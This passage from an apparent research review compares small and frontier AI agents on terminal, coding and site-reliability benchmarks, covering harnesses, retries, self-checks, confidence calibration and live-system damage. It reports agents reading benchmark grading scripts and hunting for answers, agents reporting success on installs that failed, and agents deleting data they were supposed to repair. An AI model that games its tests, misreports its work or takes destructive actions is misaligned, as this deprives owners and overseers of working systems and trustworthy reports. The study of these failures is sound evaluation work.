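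A related problem arose when the laptop began moving memory to disk. A 24-billion-parameter model failed five runs, each lasting 244 to 355 seconds. The same work had earlier taken 41 to 48 seconds. Free memory stayed at 53% throughout.

All the main results predate the cap, so the laptop caused an unknown share of the clock failures. Models with long context windows were probably affected most.

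A cap on the context window leaves less room for the agent's history, so the harness has to manage that history well. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a window of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks with a basic harness that kept the whole history and stopped when the window was full. It solved 72 with a harness that shortened old command output as the window filled, kept the four newest results in full, and warned the model when it repeated itself. This second harness left the model's own messages intact, unlike the summaries that made Qwen3-8B loop more often. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two harnesses had similar results. Lewis tested the features together, so it's unclear how much each one contributed to the gain.

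### The case for blaming the model

The opposing view is that small models fail mainly because they reason poorly. AgentBench, which tests agents in eight environments, attributes the gap between open and commercial models to weaker long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following. ToolFailBench found that its 19 models failed far more often by never calling a tool than by misusing a result. However, it did not let models correct a rejected call, and it counted calls written as plain text as no call at all.

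The four-harness comparison is stronger evidence. GLM-5.2 completed 72.8% of tasks in its worst harness, while Tmax-9B completed 57.7% in its best, so no choice among these harnesses would bring Tmax-9B level with GLM-5.2. The database study also supports this view. In the best session recorded for each model, Qwen3-4B succeeded in all 30 runs and the older Mistral 7B in only 5. Some of that difference could come from how well each model suits the product's format, but the format did not prevent Qwen3-4B, also a small model, from succeeding.

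### Adapting the harness to the model

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how far a purpose-built harness can compensate for a weaker model on seven routine business tasks, such as approving budgets, checking attendance records and refactoring code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, read records of failed runs and rewrote the harness for each combination of task and model. The final scores came from examples not used in the rewriting.

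| Model | General harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | – |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 31.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 26.9% | 74.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% |

Performance improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations. On budget approval, Gemma rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's score in the general harness. Gemma's new harness had a step-by-step plan, fewer tools and a rule that blocked the agent from sending the same message twice. Each model needed different repairs. Qwen sometimes wrote tool calls in XML instead of JSON, while Ministral had trouble with the file-editing tool.

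The three models now succeed partly because Gemini worked out the procedure in advance and wrote it into the harness. This works best for repetitive jobs. When the researchers varied the number of workflows in two of the tasks, the average score fell from 89.1% with the fewest to 68.0% with the most. An administrator who sets up the same kind of shared directory for thirty departments could benefit a great deal, but one who handles a different fault every day would gain less.

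Ministral, the smallest and weakest of the three models, also gained the least. It did not improve at code refactoring and stayed at zero on two tasks, including monitoring stock levels, where Qwen rose from 9.4% to 96.7%. A harness can supply a plan and simpler tools, but the model must still be able to carry out each step.

### Rules drawn from past failures

A harness can also use rules that intervene only when a run reaches a situation that has led to failure before. In *FIRE* (2026), Agarwal and Jain tested such rules on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one typical failure, an agent started a working server, confirmed that it responded, and then ended its run. The server shut down with the agent's session, so the grader found nothing running. The new rule applied to any task that required a service to keep running. If the agent tried to finish without detaching the server from its session and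 testing it with a later command, the harness told it to do both.

Agarwal and Jain tested whether the content of the rules mattered by comparing them with generic advice given at the same moments. The test covered 14 tasks to which the rules applied, with two attempts at each.

| Intervention | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Specific rules | 17 of 28 |
| No intervention | 11 of 28 |
| Generic advice at the same moments | 10 of 28 |
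| Instruction to verify the work | 11 of 28 |
| Instruction to reconsider the solution | 12 of 28 |

Generic reminders to check the work had almost no effect. Specific rules did 25 points better than generic advice, a promising difference that falls just short of the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.061). The rules also came from failures on the same set of tasks, so they might help less on other tasks. Both researchers founded the company that makes the software used to apply the rules.

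The test used GPT-5.6 Terra, one of three closed models in the study. On the wider benchmark, each model received its own rules, and pass^2 rose from 50.6% to 54.0% for Luna, from 55.2% to 60.9% for Terra and from 64.4% to 73.6% for Sol. Nobody has shown that open models would gain as much. In one task, the rule made Terra make the required comparison in both attempts, but both failed because Terra could not write a correct program. Small models would probably fail for this reason more often.

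### A shell or a set of tools?

An owner can give an agent an open shell or a fixed set of structured tools, each with named fields. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on office and professional tasks, but tested only two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, Opus scored 69.4% with only a shell and 44.9% with only structured tools. GPT-5.5 scored 67.1% and 45.3%. On a second benchmark, the shell's advantage was 5 to 7 points. Adding the structured tools to the shell did not measurably improve results.

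The shell's advantage may be partly that it let agents reach things that the 60 structured tools, which the researchers built themselves for TheAgentCompany, did not cover. During development, agents with a shell also took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, so the researchers had to block access to the scripts.

These results may not apply to small models. Frontier models are fluent in Bash, and Fan and colleagues found that models without that fluency did better with ready-made tools. Structured tools also limit what an agent can do by mistake. An agent that can only create directories and set group permissions can't run `chmod -R 777 /srv`.

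## Do extra attempts help, and can a small model tell which attempt worked?

An owner can run the same small model several times on a job and keep the best result, instead of changing the harness. This helps only if the model sometimes succeeds and something can identify the attempt that worked. Suvarna and colleagues measured both in October 2026 and tested whether models can predict their own success.

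### What do 32 attempts add?

Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 each made 32 attempts at every task in TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the vanillux2agent harness. The table shows the TBLite results.

| Model | Average success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% |

Extra attempts narrowed the gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 from 17.7 points to 8.0. The initial gap uses GLM-5.2's 72.8% score from the 32-attempt runs. It would be 24.6 points using the 79.7% score from the paper's harness comparison.

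On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B with 32 attempts (61.8%) scored about the same as GLM-5.2 with one (62.3%). Qwen3.5-9B reached 56.2%, so it never solved 39 of the 89 tasks. More retries would probably not help on those tasks.

Tmax-9B scores 13 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B on TBLite on the first attempt, but the two are level after 32 attempts. Tmax-9B's extra training therefore seems to have mostly made it more reliable at tasks that the original Qwen model could already complete sometimes. Other model families could behave differently, since the two small models are closely related and GLM-5.2 was the only frontier model in the study.

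All the 32-attempt figures depend on having a way to pick out a successful attempt whenever there is one. The benchmark's hidden tests did this in the experiment, but an owner using the model for a real task has no such tests.

### Choosing from the logs

Suvarna and colleagues next had each model judge the 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. The judge read the task and the log of the agent's messages, commands and output, then scored each attempt from 0 to 1. It was told to rely on evidence in the log and not on the agent's claims of success. They selected the attempt with the highest score and broke ties at random.

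| Who chooses | Success on TBLite | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Share of gap recovered on TBLite | Share of gap recovered on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |

The share of the gap recovered shows how far a judge gets from random choice toward perfect choice:

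share recovered = (success with the judge − success at random) / (success with perfect choice − success at random)

On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B recovered (54.2 − 42.0) / (85.0 − 42.0) = 12.2 / 43.0, or 28%. GLM-5.2 recovered 22.6 / 43.0, or 53%.

When Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts and chose among them itself, it did about as well as Tmax-9B did with a single attempt. When GLM-5.2 chose among the attempts instead, the success rate was 64.6%, still below the 72.8% that GLM-5.2 achieved by attempting each task once itself.

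That changes when the attempts are better. When GLM-5.2 judged Tmax-9B's attempts on TBLite, it recovered 72% of the gap, which works out to raising the success rate from 55% to about 76%. When Tmax-9B judged its own attempts, it recovered only 23% of the gap, for a success rate of about 62%.

Qwen3.5-9B rated nearly all of its attempts at the mlflow-register task as successes. Its choice among them was little better than random and passed 3% of the time. GLM-5.2 picked the one successful attempt every time.

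An owner may not need all 32 attempts. On TBLite, most of the benefit came from the first eight or so, although on Terminal-Bench 2.1 the gains continued up to 32. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B processed an average of 683,000 tokens per successful run on 27 of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks it could solve, so 32 such runs would use about 22 million tokens. Nearly all of these tokens come from the model rereading its own history, which takes less computation if the software caches it.

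Stronger models also find it hard to pick the successful attempt from logs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the average attempt. Always picking a successful attempt when there was one would have given 84.4%, so Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement.

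A small model may be more useful for choosing an agent's next action than for choosing among finished runs. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B to score each action that a larger coding agent proposed. When an action scored low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model picked one. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, fewer than 4% of steps needed alternatives.

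| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to one plain run |
|---|---|---|
| One plain run | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Choosing among three full runs | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Small judge, untrained | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| Small judge, trained | 77.2% | 1.09 |

These costs exclude the small judge because it runs locally. The 1.7-point gain is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the trained judge also added 1.7 points to a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 1.13 times the cost. Choosing among three full runs gave that agent the same gain at 4.19 times the cost.

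### Does it help to run fresh tests?

A log contains only what the agent looked at. If an agent stops once the listing of the shared finance directory looks right, a judge that reads the log has to guess whether members can edit one another's files, while a judge with access to the finished container can test this directly. The second judge is also less vulnerable to fabricated success, because it doesn't depend on the agent's evidence.

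*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in judging code repairs. Running the code shows how it behaves in the real environment, but each case needs its own setup and the tests can be brittle. Judging the code without running it takes few resources, but superficial features such as coding style can sway the result.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that only read logs with one that ran checks, using GPT-5.6 Luna for both, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They took five recorded attempts at each task and replayed the commands from each to rebuild the container's final state. The system that ran checks first listed the requirements from the task alone, without seeing the agent's account of its work, and then tested the rebuilt container against them. In 36 tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed. The judge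 that only read logs chose a successful attempt in 24 of these tasks, and the one that ran checks did so in 30.

The true advantage is probably smaller than six tasks, because Sun and colleagues gave credit whenever a successful attempt tied for first place, which favors a system that sorts attempts into a few broad verdicts. A different log-based method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored about 28.

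The six failures with fresh tests had three causes. In two tasks, the checks relied on files that the agent had left behind, so they approved bad work. In two others, the judge read a requirement too literally and rejected the only good attempt. In the last two, the sandbox couldn't run the necessary check, for example because it required an image-recognition model.

Sun and colleagues also ran the checks while the agent was still working and sent it back to work if the checks failed. This raised the number of completed tasks from 63 to 73 out of 87, but each run took about ten times as long. They warn that less capable models may write faulty checks.

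*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also supports that warning. It asked 19 models to write tests for 222 tasks involving tool calls, application data and code repair. Every model's tests were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. GLM-5.2's tests accepted 68% of valid solutions and rejected 81% of invalid ones. The weakest model's tests accepted only 21% of valid solutions. None of the 19 models is known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a small model would probably do worse.

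In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed, about nine in ten of the wrong rejections came from tests that rejected every solution, which can't help anyone choose between them. It is easy to write a test that wrongly rejects a correct solution. On the finance directory, a test might require the listing to read exactly `drwxrws---`. But Linux adds a plus sign to the end of that string when a directory has an access control list, so the test would fail the correct solution and pass the unfinished one.

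### Can an agent trust its own checks?

Luo and colleagues studied the checks that agents run on their own work. They collected three runs of each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task from ten models in the Terminus 2 harness. For each run, they found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the container as it was then, and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the test result with the agent's own check to see whether the check was right.

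| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Solutions that passed the agent's check and were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |

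Agents checked their work in more than 99% of these runs. Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its own errors than GLM-5.2 did, possibly because its errors were more obvious. But when Qwen3.5-9B checked its work and found nothing wrong, the work was correct only 30% of the time.

This follows from how rarely the model's first solution is correct. Out of 100 first solutions, 12 are correct, and 11 of those pass the model's own check. About 27 of the 88 wrong solutions also pass, so only 11 of the about 38 passing solutions are correct. For GLM-5.2, about 42 of 67 passing solutions would be correct.

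The models differ even more in how often they repair the errors they find. GLM-5.2 fixes three in four, while Qwen3.5-9B fixes one in four. A small model often can't fix a failure it has noticed, so a reliable way to pass the job on would be valuable. Three language models labeled the runs for this study, and their labels fully matched human-reviewed ones on 77% to 87% of a small sample, so these figures are approximate.

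### Can a model predict whether it will succeed?

A model that could predict which tasks it would fail could request help before wasting any attempts. Suvarna and colleagues showed each model only the task description and prompted it to estimate its probability of success. They averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the results of the 32 attempts.

They used two measures. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose four agents each attempt two jobs, succeeding at the first and failing at the second:

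| Predictions for the two jobs | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 5 points | 0.025 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| 80% and 80% | 30 points | 0.34 |
| 10% and 90% | 0 points | 0.81 |

The third agent's Brier score is ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.34. The last agent is not overconfident on average, but its predictions are backward, and only the Brier score shows this.

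On TBLite, overconfidence was 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was 2 to 3 points higher for each model. Adding the TBLite figures to the actual success rates there gives average predicted success rates of 86%, 77% and 80%. These predictions are about the same, so most of the difference in overconfidence comes from the actual success rates.

GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, compared with about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had always predicted its own average success rate, the scores would have been lower, and therefore better, at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. By this measure, a model's average on similar jobs is a better guide for its owner than the model's own predictions.

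The predictions may still contain some information. Qwen3.5-9B predicted only an 18% chance of success on mlflow-register, and it succeeded once in 32 attempts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence can help rank tasks but must be recalibrated before it can be treated as a probability. An owner could recalibrate it with a record of past jobs. If jobs rated at 80% have succeeded 40% of the time, a new rating of 80% should be read as about a 40% chance of success.

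Even frontier models are overconfident after seeing the finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, asking each to review patches that the same model had written for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance that its patches were correct, but only 35% were. Its estimates after seeing the patch were no better at separating successes from failures than its estimates before starting.

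When the reviewers were asked whether a patch was correct, they rated 72% of failed patches at least 70% likely to work. Asking them to look for bugs instead lowered that share to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell by the same amount for good and bad patches, so recalibrating the scores from ordinary reviews would have had the same effect without the extra cost.

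Training can help a small model predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for confidence that matched the outcome of text-based household tasks. The agent learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail, so this would help it decide when to ask for help but not which of several attempts to keep.

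### Retry, ask for help or use a larger model?

Much of the money spent on agents goes to tasks they never complete. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that failed tasks accounted for 83% to 99% of each model's spending on long terminal tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, cost an average of $664 for each task it failed and $101 for each one it solved.

Trying a small model first can still save money. Suppose a small-model run costs s, a large-model run costs L, and the small model succeeds with probability p. If the system detects every failure and reruns the task on the large model, the expected cost is s + (1 − p)L. This is less than L whenever p is greater than s/L. A small model that costs a tenth as much therefore saves money on average if it succeeds more than one time in ten.

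In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement from recorded SWE-bench Verified runs. The 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash tried each task first. If it failed or ran out of time, the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 started the task from scratch.

| | Large model only | Small model first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 71.2% | 73.4% |
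| GPU-hours for 466 tasks | 2,585 | 2,160 |
| Average time per task | 42 minutes | 85 minutes |

The saving was 16.4%, but the wait doubled. If the system had known each task's difficulty perfectly and sent hard tasks straight to the large model, the saving would have risen only to 17.9%. The difference was small because the simulation used the benchmark's hidden tests to decide when the small model had failed. Without those tests, the system would keep any faulty patch that looked finished, and the success rate would fall. An owner who relies on a small model's own check would have the same problem.

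Another option is to hand over to a stronger model partway through a run. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) trained a simple statistical rule to determine when the stronger model should continue from a cheap agent's current state. With this rule, the system solved 159 of 274 text-based household tasks, compared with 137 when the handover came at a fixed step, at a similar cost. The rule uses features of the task and the run, so it needs no extra model call and doesn't rely on the agent's stated confidence.

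*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) tested the reverse arrangement, in which a large model delegates work to a small one, and found that it did not save money. Claude Opus 5.5 either wrote code itself or assigned the work to a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on a laptop and then inspected the result. Opus succeeded in all 15 trials alone, and in 12 or 14 of 15 with the small model, depending on the conditions. At list prices, Opus cost less per success when it worked alone.

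In a second set of tasks, Opus alone succeeded 45 times out of 45, and delegation to the same small model never succeeded. Strict code-formatting rules caused some of the failures in these later trials. Jain reran 36 pieces of code that had been rejected only because the small models had renamed parameters, and 19 worked. These are one developer's results on small TypeScript tasks, so other workloads might favor delegation.

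An overconfident model will rarely ask for help. A rule to ask whenever the model put its chance of success below 80% would not have made Qwen3.5-9B ask for help with token-auth-websocket, a task it never solved. An owner can set a better rule from the model's past results on each kind of job. The model would retry a job if it has solved that kind before and a trustworthy test exists, and hand off the kinds it has never solved.

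### When is a second attempt impossible?

A second attempt on a real machine starts from whatever state the first one left, whereas a benchmark gives every attempt a new container. If an agent runs `chmod -R 777 /srv` during a failed attempt, it can't restore the original permissions on the next one without a backup, because the command overwrites them without keeping a record.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself, for example by rolling back a database transaction. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a remote store that the software doesn't control.

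Reversible changes can make retries safer and more useful. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and history at each step. When the agent gets stuck, it can return to an earlier point with notes on what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both completed more this way than by carrying on or by starting again with notes. However, the system restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to running programs.

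Choosing the best of eight attempts requires running all eight. An owner can run them on copies of the server and apply only the chosen one to the real server. But if the job includes emailing the finance department, the department will get eight emails unless the copies are cut off from the network.

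## Can agents run and repair live systems without breaking something else?

A live server keeps running after the agent stops, so any damage can affect the other people and programs that depend on it. In a benchmark container, damage that the tests don't cover has no consequences.

Suppose the finance department's files move to a new disk, and an agent attaches the disk at /srv/reports with the `mount` command. The job looks finished because staff can open their files, but the disk stays attached only until the next restart, which may be weeks away. Unless the agent also adds the disk to /etc/fstab, the list that Linux reads when it starts, /srv/reports will then be empty. A backup job that runs before anyone notices could replace the last good backup with an empty one.

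Live systems also rarely have just one clearly described problem at a time. Several faults can be active at once, and an administrator sees a stream of alerts that doesn't show which ones come from the same fault. Most research on agents in this setting concerns site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running.

### Can agents find and fix a fault?

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications in containers across many machines. Each problem runs an application under simulated user traffic and introduces a fault, such as a wrong port number, a software bug or a disk that sometimes fails to read. The agent can read logs and performance data and run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis, which another language model grades with nine yes-or-no questions,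 and then attempts a repair. Programs then check whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times in a noisy one, which had brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a component crashing and recovering by itself. Each cell shows the figure for the quiet system first, then the figure for the noisy one.

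| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance the agent was pursuing.

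Agents often repaired a fault they had misdiagnosed. In the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 89% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly and 62% of the others. Sometimes it applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom, and sometimes it kept trying remedies until the failure stopped. Such repairs are useful during an outage, but they may only hide the symptom. Clark and colleagues note that a loop that only restarts components can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in an older benchmark, ITBench, without fixing the defects.

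Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks left out. The agents both diagnosed and repaired these correctly only 10% to 28% of the time, even without noise. On the problem with the failing disk, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run. They never suggested reading the kernel's log or the disk's health data, which an administrator would normally check early.

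Clark and colleagues didn't test any small or mid-sized models. Kimi K2.5 has downloadable weights but is far larger than a mid-sized model, so its results don't show how well a model small enough to run on a workstation would do.

There is one result for a mid-sized model on a related test, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). The test covers only the diagnosis of 59 Kubernetes incidents. The agent searches a saved copy of the logs, alerts and settings and lists the components that caused the incident. It scores zero if it misses any of them. Otherwise its score is the share of its listed components that are correct, so listing the only true cause and one wrong component scores 50%.

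When the benchmark launched in May 2026, every frontier model scored below 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, and the mid-sized Gemma 4 31B scored 37%, ahead of the frontier model Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30%. Gemma cost $0.14 per task, compared with $5.38 for Opus. Artificial Analysis has since listed GPT-5.6 Sol in first place with 56.2%.

Gemma was therefore much closer to the best model here than mid-sized models usually are on Terminal-Bench, although the standard error of its score could be as high as 6 points because there were only 59 tasks. The result is encouraging for an owner who wants a local model to read logs and suggest causes. It doesn't show whether Gemma could carry out the repair. It also doesn't show whether Gemma would damage a live system, because it worked on a saved copy.

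### What happens when faults overlap?

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a running system for about 90 minutes. During the first hour, about sixty faults arrive at an increasing rate, with about six active at once on average. Every two minutes, the benchmark starts the agent with the full alert history and the agent's saved notes, and gives it 110 seconds to act. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, so a repair counts only if it works before then.

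For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point if it correctly links alerts to the fault, another third if it also identifies the responsible service and component, and the last third if it does both and repairs the fault in time. The final score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100, so an agent that completed the first two steps for every fault but repaired none would score 67. Attempting a forbidden operation would halve the score, but no agent did so.

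Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. Nine used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, and the tenth, the runbook, used a fixed set of rules. The table shows the runbook and five of the other methods with Kimi K2.5.

| Method | Linked to alerts | Located | Repaired in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
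| ReAct | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 |
| Claude Code | 37.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 13.4 |
| Codex | 23.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 8.1 |

Keep-agent scored highest. It uses ordinary rules to group the alerts and queries the model once per visit for a diagnosis and a plan. The runbook came second, and both general coding agents did much worse, so in this setting fixed procedures were more useful than letting the agent explore freely.

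No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults within the time limit, often because the agent acted too late. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified that a service was running the wrong software version, which it could have fixed by rolling back to the previous version. It first tried two configuration changes that did nothing, then a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It tried the rollback two minutes before the fault expired, too late for the repair to take effect. Keep-agent handled the same type of fault on another application by rolling back within about three minutes.

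These results overstate how hard an ordinary day would be, because the schedule is designed to overload the agent. In shorter runs with five faults, the ReAct agent completed all three stages for 16.7% of faults, compared with 6.7% in runs with ten faults and none in the full runs. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference.

Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. Tian and colleagues measured how many user requests failed or were slow and compared this with a run in which nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, the RAG method increased failed or slow requests by 51% and Codex increased them by 32%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RAG reduced them by 7% and Codex by 14%. But some methods that repaired no faults also appeared to reduce them by about 20%, so part of this variation is probably chance.

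Tian and colleagues did not test any small or mid-sized models. The time limit would also hinder such a model on slow hardware, because an agent that takes a minute to write each reply could take only one or two actions per visit.

### Does new software work after the agent installs it?

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on installing software, a more common job than handling faults. Each agent gets a fresh Linux virtual machine, a research paper and its code, and must make the software run. The 51 tasks use papers from 2008 to 2025. Some need a graphics processor and its drivers, five require building a custom Linux kernel, and ten involve old code that often no longer works with current tools. After the agent finishes, a hidden test runs a shortened version of an experiment from the paper.

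| Model | Tasks completed, out of 51 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 | 8% |

None of these is a small or mid-sized open model, so how well such a model would do is unknown.

In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped by itself rather than running out of time or steps. It reported success in 60 of those and partial success in 32. Most of the agents had tested something first, but the tests were too easy or checked the wrong thing. When GPT-5.3-Codex installed AdaLoRA, a method for training language models, it tested the library on a toy model and reported success. The training script from the AdaLoRA paper then failed because a required package was missing. An owner can reduce this risk by naming the exact command that must work, instead of asking the agent to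 "install" a program.

Only one of the 33 runs in which the agent reported partial success passed the hidden test, so such a report reliably indicated failure. In one of the failed runs, GPT-5.4 Mini could not adapt a 2011 storage program to a modern library and reported that the work was incomplete. GPT-5.3-Codex completed the same task by writing a 52-line compatibility file and changing eight other files.

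### What is left to do when the service works again?

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested what agents leave behind after a repair. Their twelve incidents include a failed storage array, a hung database node and a server that the agent must power on remotely. Agents had administrator rights and usually 30 minutes. Gao and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each incident, and sorted the graders' checks into three kinds:

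| Kind of check | What it tests | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The service works and its data are consistent | 91.5% (1,276 of 1,395) |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a reload of the settings | 80.9% (131 of 162) |
| Cleanup | No leftover settings, packages or open incident records remain | 38.9% (189 of 486) |

The three rates come from different sets of incidents. Only two incidents had cleanup checks, so the 38.9% figure does not show how often agents fail to clean up in general. But all 18 combinations left something unfinished at least once. The best, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, passed every check in 77.8% of its attempts.

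Some problems left after a repair are hard to see. In one incident, a storage cluster was recovering slowly from a fault, partly because of a speed limit hidden in its configuration database. Agents fixed the visible settings and saw the cluster's health improve, but they left the limit in place. Fifteen of the 18 combinations overlooked hidden settings like this at least once.

Even investigating a fault can cause damage. In another incident, the agent had to recover data from SQLite, a database that first writes recent changes to a separate file, the write-ahead log. Opening the database can make SQLite process the log and discard the data the agent needs. Thirteen of the 18 combinations lost data this way in at least one attempt, which they could have avoided by copying the database and its log first.

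None of the 18 combinations is known to use a small or mid-sized open model, and the results vary too widely between models to estimate a figure for one.

### One incident at a university computing center

One of the twelve incidents is based on a real failure involving Pelican, software that research centers use to share data. A central registry stores a key for each data server so that other machines can verify its identity. After staff rebuilt one server, its new key did not match the one in the registry, so users could not download their data.

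A complete repair updates the registry, restores the services that depend on it and closes the incident. The grader makes 15 checks, and attempts failed them in three typical ways:

| What a complete repair requires | How some agents failed |
|---|---|
| The registry trusts the server's new key | They saw the status "approved" and never compared the keys, so the old record stayed |
| Users can download data through the other servers | They fixed the keys but made another server unreachable |
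| The incident record is closed | They restored downloads but left the marker for an open incident |

The strongest attempts usually passed 14 of the 15 checks and missed only the marker. Only one of the 54 attempts, a run by Grok 4.5, closed the incident. When nearly every attempt misses the same step, the instruction may be partly at fault, as it was in many of Terminal-Bench's faulty tasks.

Other administrators rely on these markers. If one stays open, somebody may spend an hour investigating a problem that no longer exists, or ignore the marker the next time it appears. An owner who wants an agent to close tickets, delete temporary files or restore changed limits should list these as separate requirements and check each one.

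### How often do agents cause damage?

Gao and colleagues also had a language model look for dangerous actions in the logs of 515 runs. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Most of the flagged commands were attempts to find the benchmark's tests or answers, but five could have caused real harm:

- Grok 4.5 (once) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (twice) deleted data they were supposed to repair. The deletions included live copies of database records and the contents of a database node, which the agent wiped to make it rejoin its cluster.
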